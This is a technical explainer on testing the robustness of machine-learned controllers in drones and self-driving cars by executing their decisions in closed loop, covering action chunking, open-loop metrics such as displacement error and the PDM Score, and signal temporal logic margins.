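# Testing the robustness of machine-learned decisions in autonomous physical systems by executing them

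## Machine-learned decisions in physical systems and the loop they act in

A cyber-physical system is a physical machine or process that software controls through sensors and actuators, such as a car, drone, warehouse robot or insulin pump. Engineers used to write most of that software by hand, but they increasingly leave some of the control to a decision component, a machine-learned program that proposes actions such as a steering angle, a grip or a change of height. To test the robustness of such a component by execution, an evaluator lets the machine, or a simulation of it, carry out the proposed actions and measures what the machine then does. The evaluator repeats this under disturbances such as a gust of wind, a blurred camera or a heavier load. Each run is judged by the machine's behaviour rather than by the proposals, and it succeeds if that behaviour meets a requirement the evaluator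 wrote down beforehand.

Machines differ in how much of their decision-making comes from training. *Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides an autonomous vehicle's software into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings from sensor data; planning, which works on timescales from the whole trip down to fractions of a second; and control, which turns the planned path into steering and braking within milliseconds. A learned component can fill any of these roles, and some recent robot models go straight from camera images and a written instruction to motor commands. This makes failures hard to trace. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that a wrong action does not by itself show whether the fault lies in the sensor, perception, reasoning or action selection. Executing the decisions tests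 the whole chain at once, so finding the faulty part takes further work.

### A delivery drone

One example is a small delivery drone with a camera and a learned policy. It must stay at least 1.5 m from every obstacle and reach a landing pad within 60 seconds. The drone is imaginary, and all but one of its numbers are illustrative.

The 1.5 m limit is used at ICST's *UAV Testing Competition*, where software-testing researchers write programs that place obstacles in the path of a simulated drone. A test counts as critical if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle, and it earns more points the closer the drone comes, up to five for less than 0.25 m (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026, *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*). The limit is a convention, and a larger aircraft would need a larger one. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*,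 take it from an earlier study, which based it on the size of the drone, and explain that the gap leaves room for sudden changes such as wind. For their own safety labels, they preferred to judge flights by hand.

### One turn of the loop

The drone's sensors measure its situation, the decision component proposes an action, the motors execute it, and the sensors measure the new state. That last measurement is the execution feedback, and it also starts the next turn. Three equations describe the cycle:

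x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = h(x(t)) + v(t)

u(t) = policy(y(t))

The index t counts time steps, each a tenth of a second for the drone. The state x(t) contains everything about the present that affects what happens next, including position, speed, tilt, battery charge and the location of the obstacles. The action u(t) might be a velocity command. The function f represents the physics that turn the current state and action into the next state, and w(t) is anything else that affects the next state, such as a gust or a weak motor. The observation y(t) is what the decision component receives. The function h describes what error-free sensors would output in state x(t), and v(t) is the measurement error added to that output. Even when v(t) is zero, y(t) usually contains less information than x(t). For example, a forward-facing camera doesn't capture the wall behind the drone.

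Suppose the drone is 1.55 m from a wall and its camera measures 1.60 m, so v(t) is +0.05. The policy proposes moving 0.05 m towards the wall, which would leave a safe 1.55 m if the camera were right. During the move, a gust pushes the drone another 0.02 m closer. The true clearance is now 1.55 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 1.48 m, which violates the requirement.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives

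x(t+1) = f(x(t), policy(h(x(t)) + v(t)), w(t)).

An error in one measurement thus changes the action, which changes the next state, which changes the next observation. If the policy is deterministic, the starting state x(0) and the sequences w and v determine the entire run. A test case is a choice of these three things. Many robot policies, however, are stochastic. For example, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) studies policies that start from fresh random noise each time they generate actions, so the same test case can produce different runs.

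A disturbance is any departure from nominal conditions in sensing, instructions, actuation, dynamics or surroundings. Sensing errors enter through v, and disturbances in actuation, dynamics or surroundings enter through w or the starting state. A faulty instruction, such as a garbled delivery address, would need an additional input to the policy, which the equations leave out for simplicity. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) omits w, treats the next state as a random draw that depends on x(t) and u(t), and describes lasting changes, such as extra mass, by parameters that alter f. Keeping w separate is useful for testing because the evaluator can record exactly which gust struck in which run and replay it.

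Real drones have more layers inside the loop. PX4, the open-source autopilot that Khatiri and colleagues tested, first computes a waypoint without regard to obstacles. A separate module, PX4-Avoidance, compares that waypoint with the camera's view and shifts it if it is too close to an obstacle. The autopilot then flies to the corrected point. PX4-Avoidance is conventional path-planning code, but a learned policy could take its place.

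### Plans, policies and action chunks

Decision components differ in how often they use a new observation. A plan is a sequence of actions fixed before execution, so it uses no new observations. A policy is a rule that chooses each action from the latest observation. A policy that outputs action chunks falls between the two. Each chunk is a short run of actions that the machine executes before the policy uses a new observation.

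Suppose the drone is meant to fly along a wall at a distance of 2.0 m, but a steady side wind pushes it towards the wall at 0.4 m per second and nothing else in the flight software corrects the drift. Under a fixed plan, the clearance falls below 1.5 m after 1.25 seconds, and the drone keeps following the plan. A policy that receives an observation every tenth of a second can respond after 0.04 m of drift. A policy that executes half-second chunks of actions can't respond until the drone has drifted 0.2 m.

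Half a second is a realistic figure. In experiments with real robot arms, Black and colleagues used a model that outputs chunks of 50 actions, each lasting 20 milliseconds, for one second of motion. The number of actions in a chunk is the prediction horizon, and the number the robot executes before switching to a new chunk is the execution horizon. In the standard procedure, which they used as a baseline, the robot executes 25 actions and then pauses while the model computes the next chunk. Computation and network delay take about a tenth of a second, so the last of the 25 actions is based on a camera image more than half a second old.

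One reason to execute a chunk of several actions before taking a new observation is that each new chunk may follow a different strategy from the last (left of the obstacle, then right of it), and frequent switching makes the robot jerk. Researchers also cite compounding errors: a small mistake takes the robot into a situation that its training data did not cover, where it makes a larger one, and fewer decisions mean fewer occasions for this. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that a different reason matters more. Human demonstrators act partly from memory, while most policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, and a longer chunk compensates for the difference. When they trained policies on demonstrations from an artificial expert whose choices depended only on the current scene, the policies did best when they took a new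 observation after every action. So did policies with a long enough history of observations.

The execution horizon is therefore part of the system under test. The same trained network may respond quite differently to the same gust with a horizon of 1 than with a horizon of 25, so a success rate reported without the horizon is hard to interpret. A policy trained without side wind may also respond badly to it even when it receives ten observations a second.

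### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation scores proposed actions against recorded data without letting them change what happens next. For the drone, an evaluator might take video from flights by a human pilot, feed each frame to the policy and compare the velocity it proposes with the one the pilot chose. The next frame always comes from the pilot's flight, so the policy's mistakes never affect what it sees next, and a policy that scores well can still fly badly.

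Closed-loop evaluation executes the proposed actions, feeds each new state back to the decision component, and scores the resulting behaviour. A rollout is one complete execution, from a starting state to success, failure or timeout. A trace is the time-stamped record of a rollout's states and actions. The drone's trace would show its position and clearance every tenth of a second, which would let the evaluator check both halves of the requirement.

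Roboticists also speak of open-loop *execution*, meaning that the machine moves for a while without using new observations, as it does within a chunk. A policy that works in chunks can still undergo closed-loop evaluation, because each chunk starts from the state that the previous one produced. An evaluator can even execute a fixed plan and score what happens, although the plan cannot use the feedback.

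### Robustness and its near synonyms

Robustness is the degree to which a system still meets its requirement under stated disturbances. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a standard control exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Their controller keeps the pole up with the nominal push of 10 newtons but lets it fall with a push of 20 newtons. The controller is robust to some changes in force but not to this one, so calling it "robust" without naming the requirement and the disturbance tells an engineer very little.

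Accuracy is different from robustness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term to mean how close a system's results are to the true values. A drone whose distance estimates fall within 5 cm of the true distance in 99 images out of 100 is accurate on those images, but it could still hit a power line if the remaining image is the one that shows the line and a low sun.

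NIST, following an international standard, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A drone that completes 995 of 1,000 deliveries in a month of calm weather, the condition its operator specified, is reliable in that weather. Whether it is also robust depends on how it performs when the weather changes.

Resilience is broader than robustness, and Bagchi and colleagues use the term for the ability of a whole system, including its people, to withstand adverse events, recover from them and adapt. Suppose the drone's camera fails mid-flight. The drone hovers, a remote operator takes over, and the parcel arrives at a spare pad four minutes late. The flight failed the 60-second requirement, so the drone is not robust to losing its camera, but the delivery service showed some resilience.

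An optimal decision is the best one by some measure under assumed conditions. One of the drone's routes to the pad takes 41 seconds and passes 1.6 m from a wall; another takes 50 seconds and stays at least 3 m from everything. In still air, both meet the clearance requirement, and the first is optimal for time. If a gust pushes the drone 0.2 m towards the nearest obstacle, the first route violates the requirement, while the second still meets it by a wide margin.

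### The evaluator's question

Under which disturbances, and how often, does the executed behaviour still meet the requirement?

A robustness test needs an explicit list of the changes a policy should withstand, and a recent benchmark for robot arms offers an example. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) ran ten released policies through chains of five instructions in simulation and introduced one change partway through, such as a shifted camera, different lighting or a relocated block. Each policy also ran the same chain undisturbed, with identical actions up to the affected instruction. All ten completed that instruction less often with the change, by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points. Even when a policy completed it in both runs, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next instruction in the disturbed run, a drop that an evaluation ending at the first success would have missed.

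The "how often" is needed because a single run is weak evidence. Khatiri and colleagues note that the same simulated flight can pass in one run and fail in another, because the sensors, the flight software and the simulator all have some randomness. The competition simulates each scored test three times and averages the results. Zhang and colleagues define a strict form of robustness in which no possible run may violate the requirement, but they concede that computing it is intractable. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that testers can cover even a representative sample of the situations an autonomous system may meet. A measured success rate therefore describes performance under the disturbances the evaluator chose, at the frequencies with which they occurred in the test.

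The evaluator first turns the requirement into a margin, a signed number for how far a run stayed from violating it. The evaluator then chooses which disturbances to apply and whether to test in a simulator, on a hardware rig or in the field. The next steps are to monitor the system after each action, estimate a success rate from repeated runs, and search for failures that random runs miss. Finally, the evaluator finds the vulnerable actions in a proposed sequence and chooses a plan that withstands disturbances over one that is merely efficient.

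## Why tests without execution mislead

Scoring a drone's policy on recorded flights alone is an open-loop evaluation, so it doesn't test what the policy does after its own mistakes. Those mistakes can lead to situations that its training data did not cover. Evaluators may still be tempted to use recorded flights because flying a drone hundreds of times takes a lot of resources, even in simulation.

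*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on recordings of a human driver who always stayed near the centre of the road. The recordings contain no examples of how to recover from a drift towards the side. Researchers use the term distribution shift for the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the model's own actions lead to.

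### How a small error grows

Suppose the pilot flew the delivery drone along a wall at a distance of 2.0 m, and on those frames the policy proposes drifting towards the wall at 0.05 m per second. An open-loop test records an error of 0.05 m per second, which looks harmless. The outcome in flight depends on what the policy does at 1.9 m or 1.8 m, but the recordings contain no frames from those distances.

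- If the error is the same at every distance, the drone reaches the 1.5 m limit after 10 seconds.
- If the error grows by 0.03 m per second for every 0.1 m the drone has strayed, the drone reaches the limit in less than 5 seconds.
- If the policy steers back by 0.03 m per second for every 0.1 m strayed, the drift stops at a clearance of about 1.83 m and the drone never violates the requirement.

All three policies get the same open-loop score.

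Developers can teach a policy to steer back into its lane. Tampuu and colleagues describe several methods, such as shifting the recorded camera images to look as if the car had left its lane, or adding noise to the human's steering so that the recordings include recoveries. Such training could turn the second policy into the third, but a test on ordinary recordings might barely show the improvement.

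### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. Let e be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the T steps of the expert's own runs, and let each step of a run cost between 0 and 1. Then

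expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + eT².

If errors do not compound, the extra cost is only of order eT. For e = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of flight for the drone, eT is 0.1 and eT² is 10.

The square appears because one mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. In the worst case, all the error falls on the first step, where an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 0.1 probability of error. If that error makes all 100 steps wrong, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the errors are spread evenly, a typical one comes about halfway through, and the expected number is about 5. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example whose formula gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same error rate and number of steps.

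So the bound is an upper limit that some systems reach, not a forecast for any particular drone. A policy that steers back has a far lower total cost. The bound is also uninformative once e reaches 1/T, because the total cost can't exceed T anyway. A policy that agrees with the expert 99% of the time therefore has no guarantee over 100 steps.

Ross and colleagues also prove a linear bound, in which the extra cost is at most ueT. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, so u is small wherever the expert can recover quickly. But e is now the error rate in the states that *the policy* reaches, which an evaluator can only measure by executing the policy. Their training method, DAgger, runs the policy, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the policy visited, and retrains on everything collected so far.

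Later theoretical results are more favourable to plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to T rather than T². If the total reward also stays within a fixed range regardless of run length, the number doesn't grow with T. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs likewise did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert. However, they show that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general for experts who act partly at random.

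These results assume that the policy can represent the expert exactly, and they concern how much data a developer needs for training. They don't help an evaluator who has only a measured disagreement rate. Foster and colleagues confirm that the older conversion from disagreement to performance loss is tight even for systems with three states.

### Displacement error and driving

Most of the evidence on how far the two kinds of test disagree in practice comes from self-driving research, where many groups publish both open-loop and closed-loop results. The traditional open-loop measure is displacement error, the average distance between the positions a model plans and those the human driver reached over the next few seconds. Even before errors compound, this measure is flawed because it treats an error of half a metre towards an empty lane the same as one towards a cyclist, and counts a safe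 route around the other side of an obstacle as a large error.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts two earlier findings that cast doubt on open-loop testing. In 2023, Dauner, Hallgarten, Geiger and Chitta found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving quality, and the method that ranked first open-loop in that year's nuPlan driving challenge drove poorly in closed loop. In 2024, Li, Yu and colleagues showed that a small network that received only the car's speed and acceleration could match the best displacement errors on nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings. About three quarters of the nuScenes scenes are simple straight driving, so continuing as before is usually close to what the human did.

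Wang and colleagues then compared newer systems, using Bench2Drive for the closed-loop side. This benchmark runs each system on 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA, with 44 kinds of traffic situation and with other vehicles that react. Its main result is the Driving Score:

Driving Score = average over routes of (share of the route completed × penalty factors)

The penalty factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 1 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, or 42 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. One of the two scoring protocols also multiplies by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction, while the other reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit. The system Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first protocol and 73.86 under the second.

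Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and Driving Score for seven systems scored under the first protocol. A rank correlation is 1 if both measures put the systems in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite, so a useful error measure should give a value close to −1. The seven pairs of values printed in the paper give −0.14. Neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a size of about 0.79 with seven systems. The result also depends heavily on TCP, which has by far the largest error and the lowest score. Without it, the correlation becomes +0.37, which would mean that larger errors go with better driving.

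One system can drive much better than another without having a smaller displacement error. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, list two variants of TCP with the same displacement error, 1.70 m, but Driving Scores of 40.70 and 59.90. Their own system, iPad, has a larger error than the older UniAD (0.97 m against 0.73 m) but a much higher Driving Score (65.02 against 45.81).

### A better open-loop score

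*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) is meant to test the consequences of a model's decisions while keeping the convenience of recordings. The model receives real sensor data once and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model gets no new observation during those four seconds, so the test is still open-loop for the decision component.

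The result is the PDM Score, named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model:

PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC (no collisions) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. TTC is 0 if the car comes too close, in time, to a collision, and C is 0 if acceleration or jerk exceeds a comfort limit. EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route as a share of what a rule-based planner estimates is safely possible. A smooth, safe path with an EP of 0.8 scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 12 = 0.92. The score drops to 0.75 if the car covers only half that distance, and to 0 if it causes a collision with another vehicle.

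The team also removed easy scenes. On the unfiltered recordings, a baseline that kept its speed and direction constant scored 79%, against 91% for the human drivers. After filtering, the baseline scored 22% and the humans 95%. A network without cameras still scored 65.6% on the final test set, but every system that used sensors scored more than 83%, so driving without sensors is a disadvantage here, unlike on nuScenes.

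To check the score against closed-loop driving, Dauner and colleagues ran 151 planners through 396 scenarios in a separate simulator. For every type of planner they tried, the PDM Score tracked closed-loop performance better than a displacement-based score. Agreement improved when they cut the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4, as one would expect if errors accumulate over time, although shorter runs also resemble the open-loop test more closely. Replacing the replayed traffic with vehicles that react made little difference. The planners received perfect information about their surroundings, so the study leaves out perception errors. Also, 114 of the 151 planners were variants of two learned designs. Dauner and colleagues warn that a high PDM Score doesn't always mean a high closed-loop score.

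### Eight systems on both tests

Wang and colleagues found eight systems with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. All eight Driving Scores use the protocol that reports speed separately.

| System | No collisions (NC) | Progress (EP) | PDM Score | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.02 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.15 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.77 |
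| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.15 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.86 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.71 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 59.95 |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.81 |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.90, much better than for displacement error. Progress alone reaches 0.83, while the collision score reaches only 0.45, partly because all eight systems score close to 100 on it.

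SafeDrive is the main exception. It has the best collision score of the eight and ranks third by PDM Score, but only fifth by Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution. They say the car avoids every risk, drives too slowly, and incurs penalties for slowness and timeouts that NAVSIM doesn't impose. This explanation fits their own data badly. By their account, the protocol behind these scores leaves slow driving out of the Driving Score. And the two systems that overtake SafeDrive in closed loop, VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, make less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM. The cause could just as well be the reactions of other vehicles, or a difference between the versions of SafeDrive that took the two tests. Traces of the individual routes would settle this by showing whether SafeDrive lost its points to collisions, red lights or unfinished routes.

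The figure of 0.90 is also less certain than it looks. With eight systems, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest systems, and among the top five, which a developer would be choosing between, the correlation is 0.60. The systems also differ in their cameras, network sizes and training data. Most of the Driving Scores come from single evaluations, and Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same model at around 5 points. The sample is too small to choose between formulas, since multiplying NC, DAC and EP also gives 0.90, as does adding DAC and EP.

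### Collision scores that pointed the wrong way

Comparing versions of a single system avoids most of these differences. Guo and colleagues took 20 checkpoints of iPad, copies of the model saved at different points in training, and compared their open-loop scores on Bench2Drive recordings with their closed-loop results. The overall and progress scores rose with closed-loop performance, but the collision and time-to-collision scores fell. Choosing the checkpoint with the best open-loop collision score would therefore have tended to select a model that drove worse. The comfort score also fell as closed-loop performance improved, which they attribute to the many emergencies in Bench2Drive that require hard braking.

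Wang and colleagues suggest that the collision result arises because recorded vehicles don't react. Suppose a car merges into a gap and the driver behind would have eased off. In the replay, that driver keeps going and hits the car, so a reasonable merge counts as a crash. A replay can also make a dangerous move look safe. In their example, a car cuts in narrowly without a collision, but the driver behind might have swerved or braked hard. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since reactive traffic made so little difference in the NAVSIM experiments. The checkpoints were also all from late in training, when iPad had stabilised, so they may have differed too little for the correlations to mean much.

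Displacement error predicted driving quality better here than it had across systems, with smaller errors accompanying better driving. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result from Waymo, where Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that open-loop loss predicted closed-loop failures fairly consistently within one family of models, but not between families.

### When an open-loop score is good enough

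Open-loop tests are orders of magnitude faster than closed-loop evaluation in CARLA, which takes hours per model. NAVSIM also gives a deterministic model the same score every time. Because the images are real recordings, the result doesn't depend on how realistically a simulator renders a street. Developers who save a new checkpoint every few hours need a test this fast to decide which checkpoints to evaluate in closed loop.

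In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that displacement measures alone provide limited evidence of safe driving. Better scores, such as the PDM Score, can provide more evidence if the evaluator first checks them against closed-loop runs. The eight systems in the table above form 28 pairs. In all 16 pairs whose PDM Scores differ by more than 3 points, the system with the higher score also does better on Bench2Drive. In 3 of the 12 closer pairs, it does worse. On this evidence, a 5-point lead is a useful sign of better closed-loop driving, but a 2-point lead is not. The 3-point threshold comes from these same eight systems, so it would probably separate new ones less cleanly.

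The same approach works for the drone, although none of this evidence comes from drones. Suppose a team has 40 checkpoints of one policy. It scores all of them on recorded flights, then flies ten of them, spread across the range of scores, in closed loop. If the scores and the closed-loop flights rank the ten in broadly the same order, the team notes the largest score gap between any two checkpoints whose order was reversed in closed loop. It can then drop any checkpoint that trails the best score by more than that gap, and it should fly all the others. If the rankings don't agree, the team should stop using the score for this policy. The team must repeat the check whenever it changes the network design, the execution horizon or the kind of place the drone flies in, and once developers start tuning the policy to raise the score.

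If a proposed path runs into a wall, that is a good reason to reject the checkpoint without flying it, because the wall won't move. A predicted collision with a person or another drone is weaker evidence, because either might have moved out of the way.

Even a score that passes these checks doesn't measure robustness, because the recordings contain only the wind the pilot happened to fly in.

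## Turning the requirement into a measurable margin

Flying the drone in closed loop produces a trace, from which the evaluator must determine whether the flight met the requirement and by how much. The requirement is to stay at least 1.5 m from every obstacle and reach the landing pad within 60 seconds. Before a program can check this, someone must settle details such as whether clearance is measured from the drone's centre or its rotor tips, and how close to the pad is close enough. In the examples below, clearance is the distance from the rotor tips to the nearest obstacle, and the drone has reached the pad once it is within 0.5 m of the pad's centre. Both distances should come from the simulator or an external tracking system. If they came from the drone's own camera, and that camera overestimated distances, the same error that caused a violation would also hide it.

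### Pass or fail, score, and margin

The simplest output is pass or fail. Every success rate depends on it, but it does not distinguish a flight that clears a wall by 1.51 m from one that clears it by 4 m. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler (2010) object that physical systems involve noise, numerical errors and guessed parameters, any of which could reverse a narrow result. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) plot two signals that must rise above 10 within two time units whenever they drop below −10. Both signals pass, but a little added noise makes one of them fail.

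A weighted score keeps more detail, but a good result on one measure can offset a failure on another. Under the Driving Score used on Bench2Drive, a car that finishes its route but hits another vehicle gets 60, while a car that drives safely but stops after 55% of the route gets 55. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because the controller learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that a high reward doesn't guarantee that the controller meets a given requirement, and that rewards can't directly express some timing requirements, such as stopping within the next three seconds.

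A margin is positive if the flight met the requirement and negative if it didn't. Its size shows how close the flight came to the opposite result. Its main weakness is that it usually depends on a single moment of the flight.

### Signal temporal logic

To compute a margin, the evaluator first writes the requirement in a formal language, usually signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004. Its basic unit is an inequality about the current state, such as "clearance − 1.5 ≥ 0". Larger formulas combine these inequalities with logical words and time windows. In the table, A and B stand for any formulas, and a and b are the start and end of a window, counted from the current time t.

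| Formula | What it requires at time t | Its margin at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | The inequality holds now | The value of f(x) at time t |
| not A | A does not hold | The margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | Both hold | The smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | At least one holds | The larger of the two margins |
| always(a, b) A | A holds throughout the window | The smallest margin of A in the window |
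| eventually(a, b) A | A holds at some moment in the window | The largest margin of A in the window |
| A until(a, b) B | B holds at some moment in the window, and A holds until then | See below |

A requirement can also have the form "A until B", such as a drone gripping its parcel until it is over the pad. For each moment in the window, the evaluator takes the smaller of B's margin at that moment and A's smallest margin up to it. The requirement's margin is the largest of these values. Many papers write "always" as a square or a G, and "eventually" as a diamond or an F.

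The margin for "always" is a minimum because one bad moment breaks the requirement, while the margin for "eventually" is a maximum because one good moment meets it. Fainekos and Pappas worked out this way of computing margins for metric temporal logic, a closely related language, and Donzé and Maler restated it for STL.

### The drone's flight as a number

In STL, the drone's requirement is

always(0, 60) (clearance − 1.5 ≥ 0) and eventually(0, 60) (0.5 − distance to pad ≥ 0)

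Flight A has five readings, ten seconds apart. The drone then stays on the pad.

| Time (s) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance (m) | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Clearance − 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Distance to pad (m) | 38 | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 − distance to pad | −37.5 | −26.5 | −15.5 | −5.5 | 0.4 |

The margin for the clearance half is the minimum of its row, 0.2 m, and the margin for the landing half is the maximum of its row, 0.4 m. Because "and" joins the two halves, the margin of the flight is the smaller value, 0.2 m. The evaluator should also record the source of this number, here the clearance at 40 seconds.

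Fainekos and Pappas treat the margin as the radius of a tube around the recorded signal and prove that every signal inside the tube gets the same pass-or-fail result. Any flight among the same obstacles that stays within 0.2 m of flight A at every moment therefore also passes.

On flight B, the clearances are 4.0, 2.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 2.8 m, and the drone again comes within 0.1 m of the pad's centre. Subtracting 1.5 m from each clearance gives 2.5, 1.1, −0.1, −0.3 and 1.3 m, so the clearance half is −0.3 m. The landing half is still 0.4 m, but the overall margin is the smaller of the two, −0.3 m, because a precise landing can't compensate for flying too close to the wall.

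Flight C has the same clearances as flight A, but the drone is late. After 60 seconds it is still 6.5 m from the pad's centre and approaching at 2 m per second, so it comes within 0.5 m three seconds after the deadline. The flight's landing half is 0.5 − 6.5 = −6.0 m, which is also its overall margin.

The next table adds a simple weighted score, the percentage of readings with enough clearance, multiplied by 0.8 if the drone is late.

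| Flight | Result | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: enough clearance, on time | Pass | 100 | 0.2 m |
| B: 0.3 m too close, on time | Fail | 60 | −0.3 m |
| C: enough clearance, 3 s late | Fail | 80 | −6.0 m |

C has a better score than B but a far worse margin. Most operators would probably prefer C, since a parcel that arrives three seconds late does less harm than a near miss with a wall.

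### Reading the number correctly

A margin of exactly zero is inconclusive, because the smallest change to the signal could reverse the verdict. Zhang and colleagues count zero as a pass. Other evaluators may treat it differently, but they should decide how to count it before the test.

The readings also have to be close enough together. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which the result of a check on separate readings also holds between them. The main one is that the signal can't change by more than the computed margin from one reading to the next. If the drone flies at no more than 2 m per second among fixed obstacles, with readings every 0.1 seconds, its clearance can dip at most 0.1 m below the lower of two neighbouring readings. A clearance margin above 0.1 m therefore rules out a violation between readings. With readings ten seconds apart, as in the table for flight A, the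 dip could be 10 m, so the table's five readings illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to test a drone.

Formulas with "or" or "eventually" can also produce a margin that is too small. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. A signal that stays at 0 could move by 2 in either direction before failing, but each half of the formula has a margin of only 1, so the computed margin is 1. This error at least makes a passing flight look less safe than it is. A passing flight's margin is exact if its requirement uses only "and" and "always".

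### When one term dominates

Flight C got such a bad margin because a late drone can easily be several metres from the pad, while clearance violations are usually only centimetres. Mixed units make the problem worse. Suppose the drone must also land with at least 20% of its battery charge, and flight A ends with 21%. The battery term is 1 percentage point and the clearance term is 0.2 m, so the minimum is 0.2 and the battery doesn't affect it, even though the charge is close to its limit. If the evaluator records clearance in centimetres, the terms become 1 and 20, and the battery sets the margin. The verdict is the same either way, but the size of the margin depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

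Published requirements mix units too. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) requires a simulated car to stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit, so the requirement's margin is the smaller of a distance and a speed.

A typical symptom is that the same term sets the margin in almost every run. This also hampers any search that looks for failures by driving the margin down. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, call this the "scale problem" and point to ForeSee, a tool that avoids it by manipulating the structure of the formula during the search.

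The simplest remedy is to normalise the terms by dividing each by a reference amount. With references of 1 m for clearance and 10 percentage points for charge, flight A's terms become 0.20 and 0.10, and the battery rightly sets the margin. But choosing the references takes judgement, and the choice can change the ranking. If the reference for distance to the pad is 30 m, flight C scores −0.20 and ranks above flight B, which scores −0.30. If it is 10 m, flight C scores −0.60 and ranks below flight B. A normalised margin also has no unit, so nobody can read it as the radius of a tube in metres. The evaluator should fix the references before the first run and publish the raw terms alongside the normalised margin.

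### When duration matters

A drone that dips to 1.2 m from a wall for a fifth of a second has the same margin, −0.3 m, as one that hovers there for 20 seconds, because the minimum ignores how long the violation lasts. The maximum, used when a signal must become positive at some point in a window, has the same weakness. Donzé and Maler draw three such signals: one is positive for much of the window, one spikes briefly, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. All three have the same margin because they reach the same peak.

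To fix this, Donzé and Maler define a separate time margin, which measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changed. Flight A reaches the pad at 50 seconds and stays there, so it has 10 seconds to spare, while flight C misses the deadline by 3 seconds. For a deadline, these times are much easier to interpret than a distance of −6.0 m. Donzé and Maler also combine the two kinds of margin, but the result is a curve of trade-offs instead of a single number.

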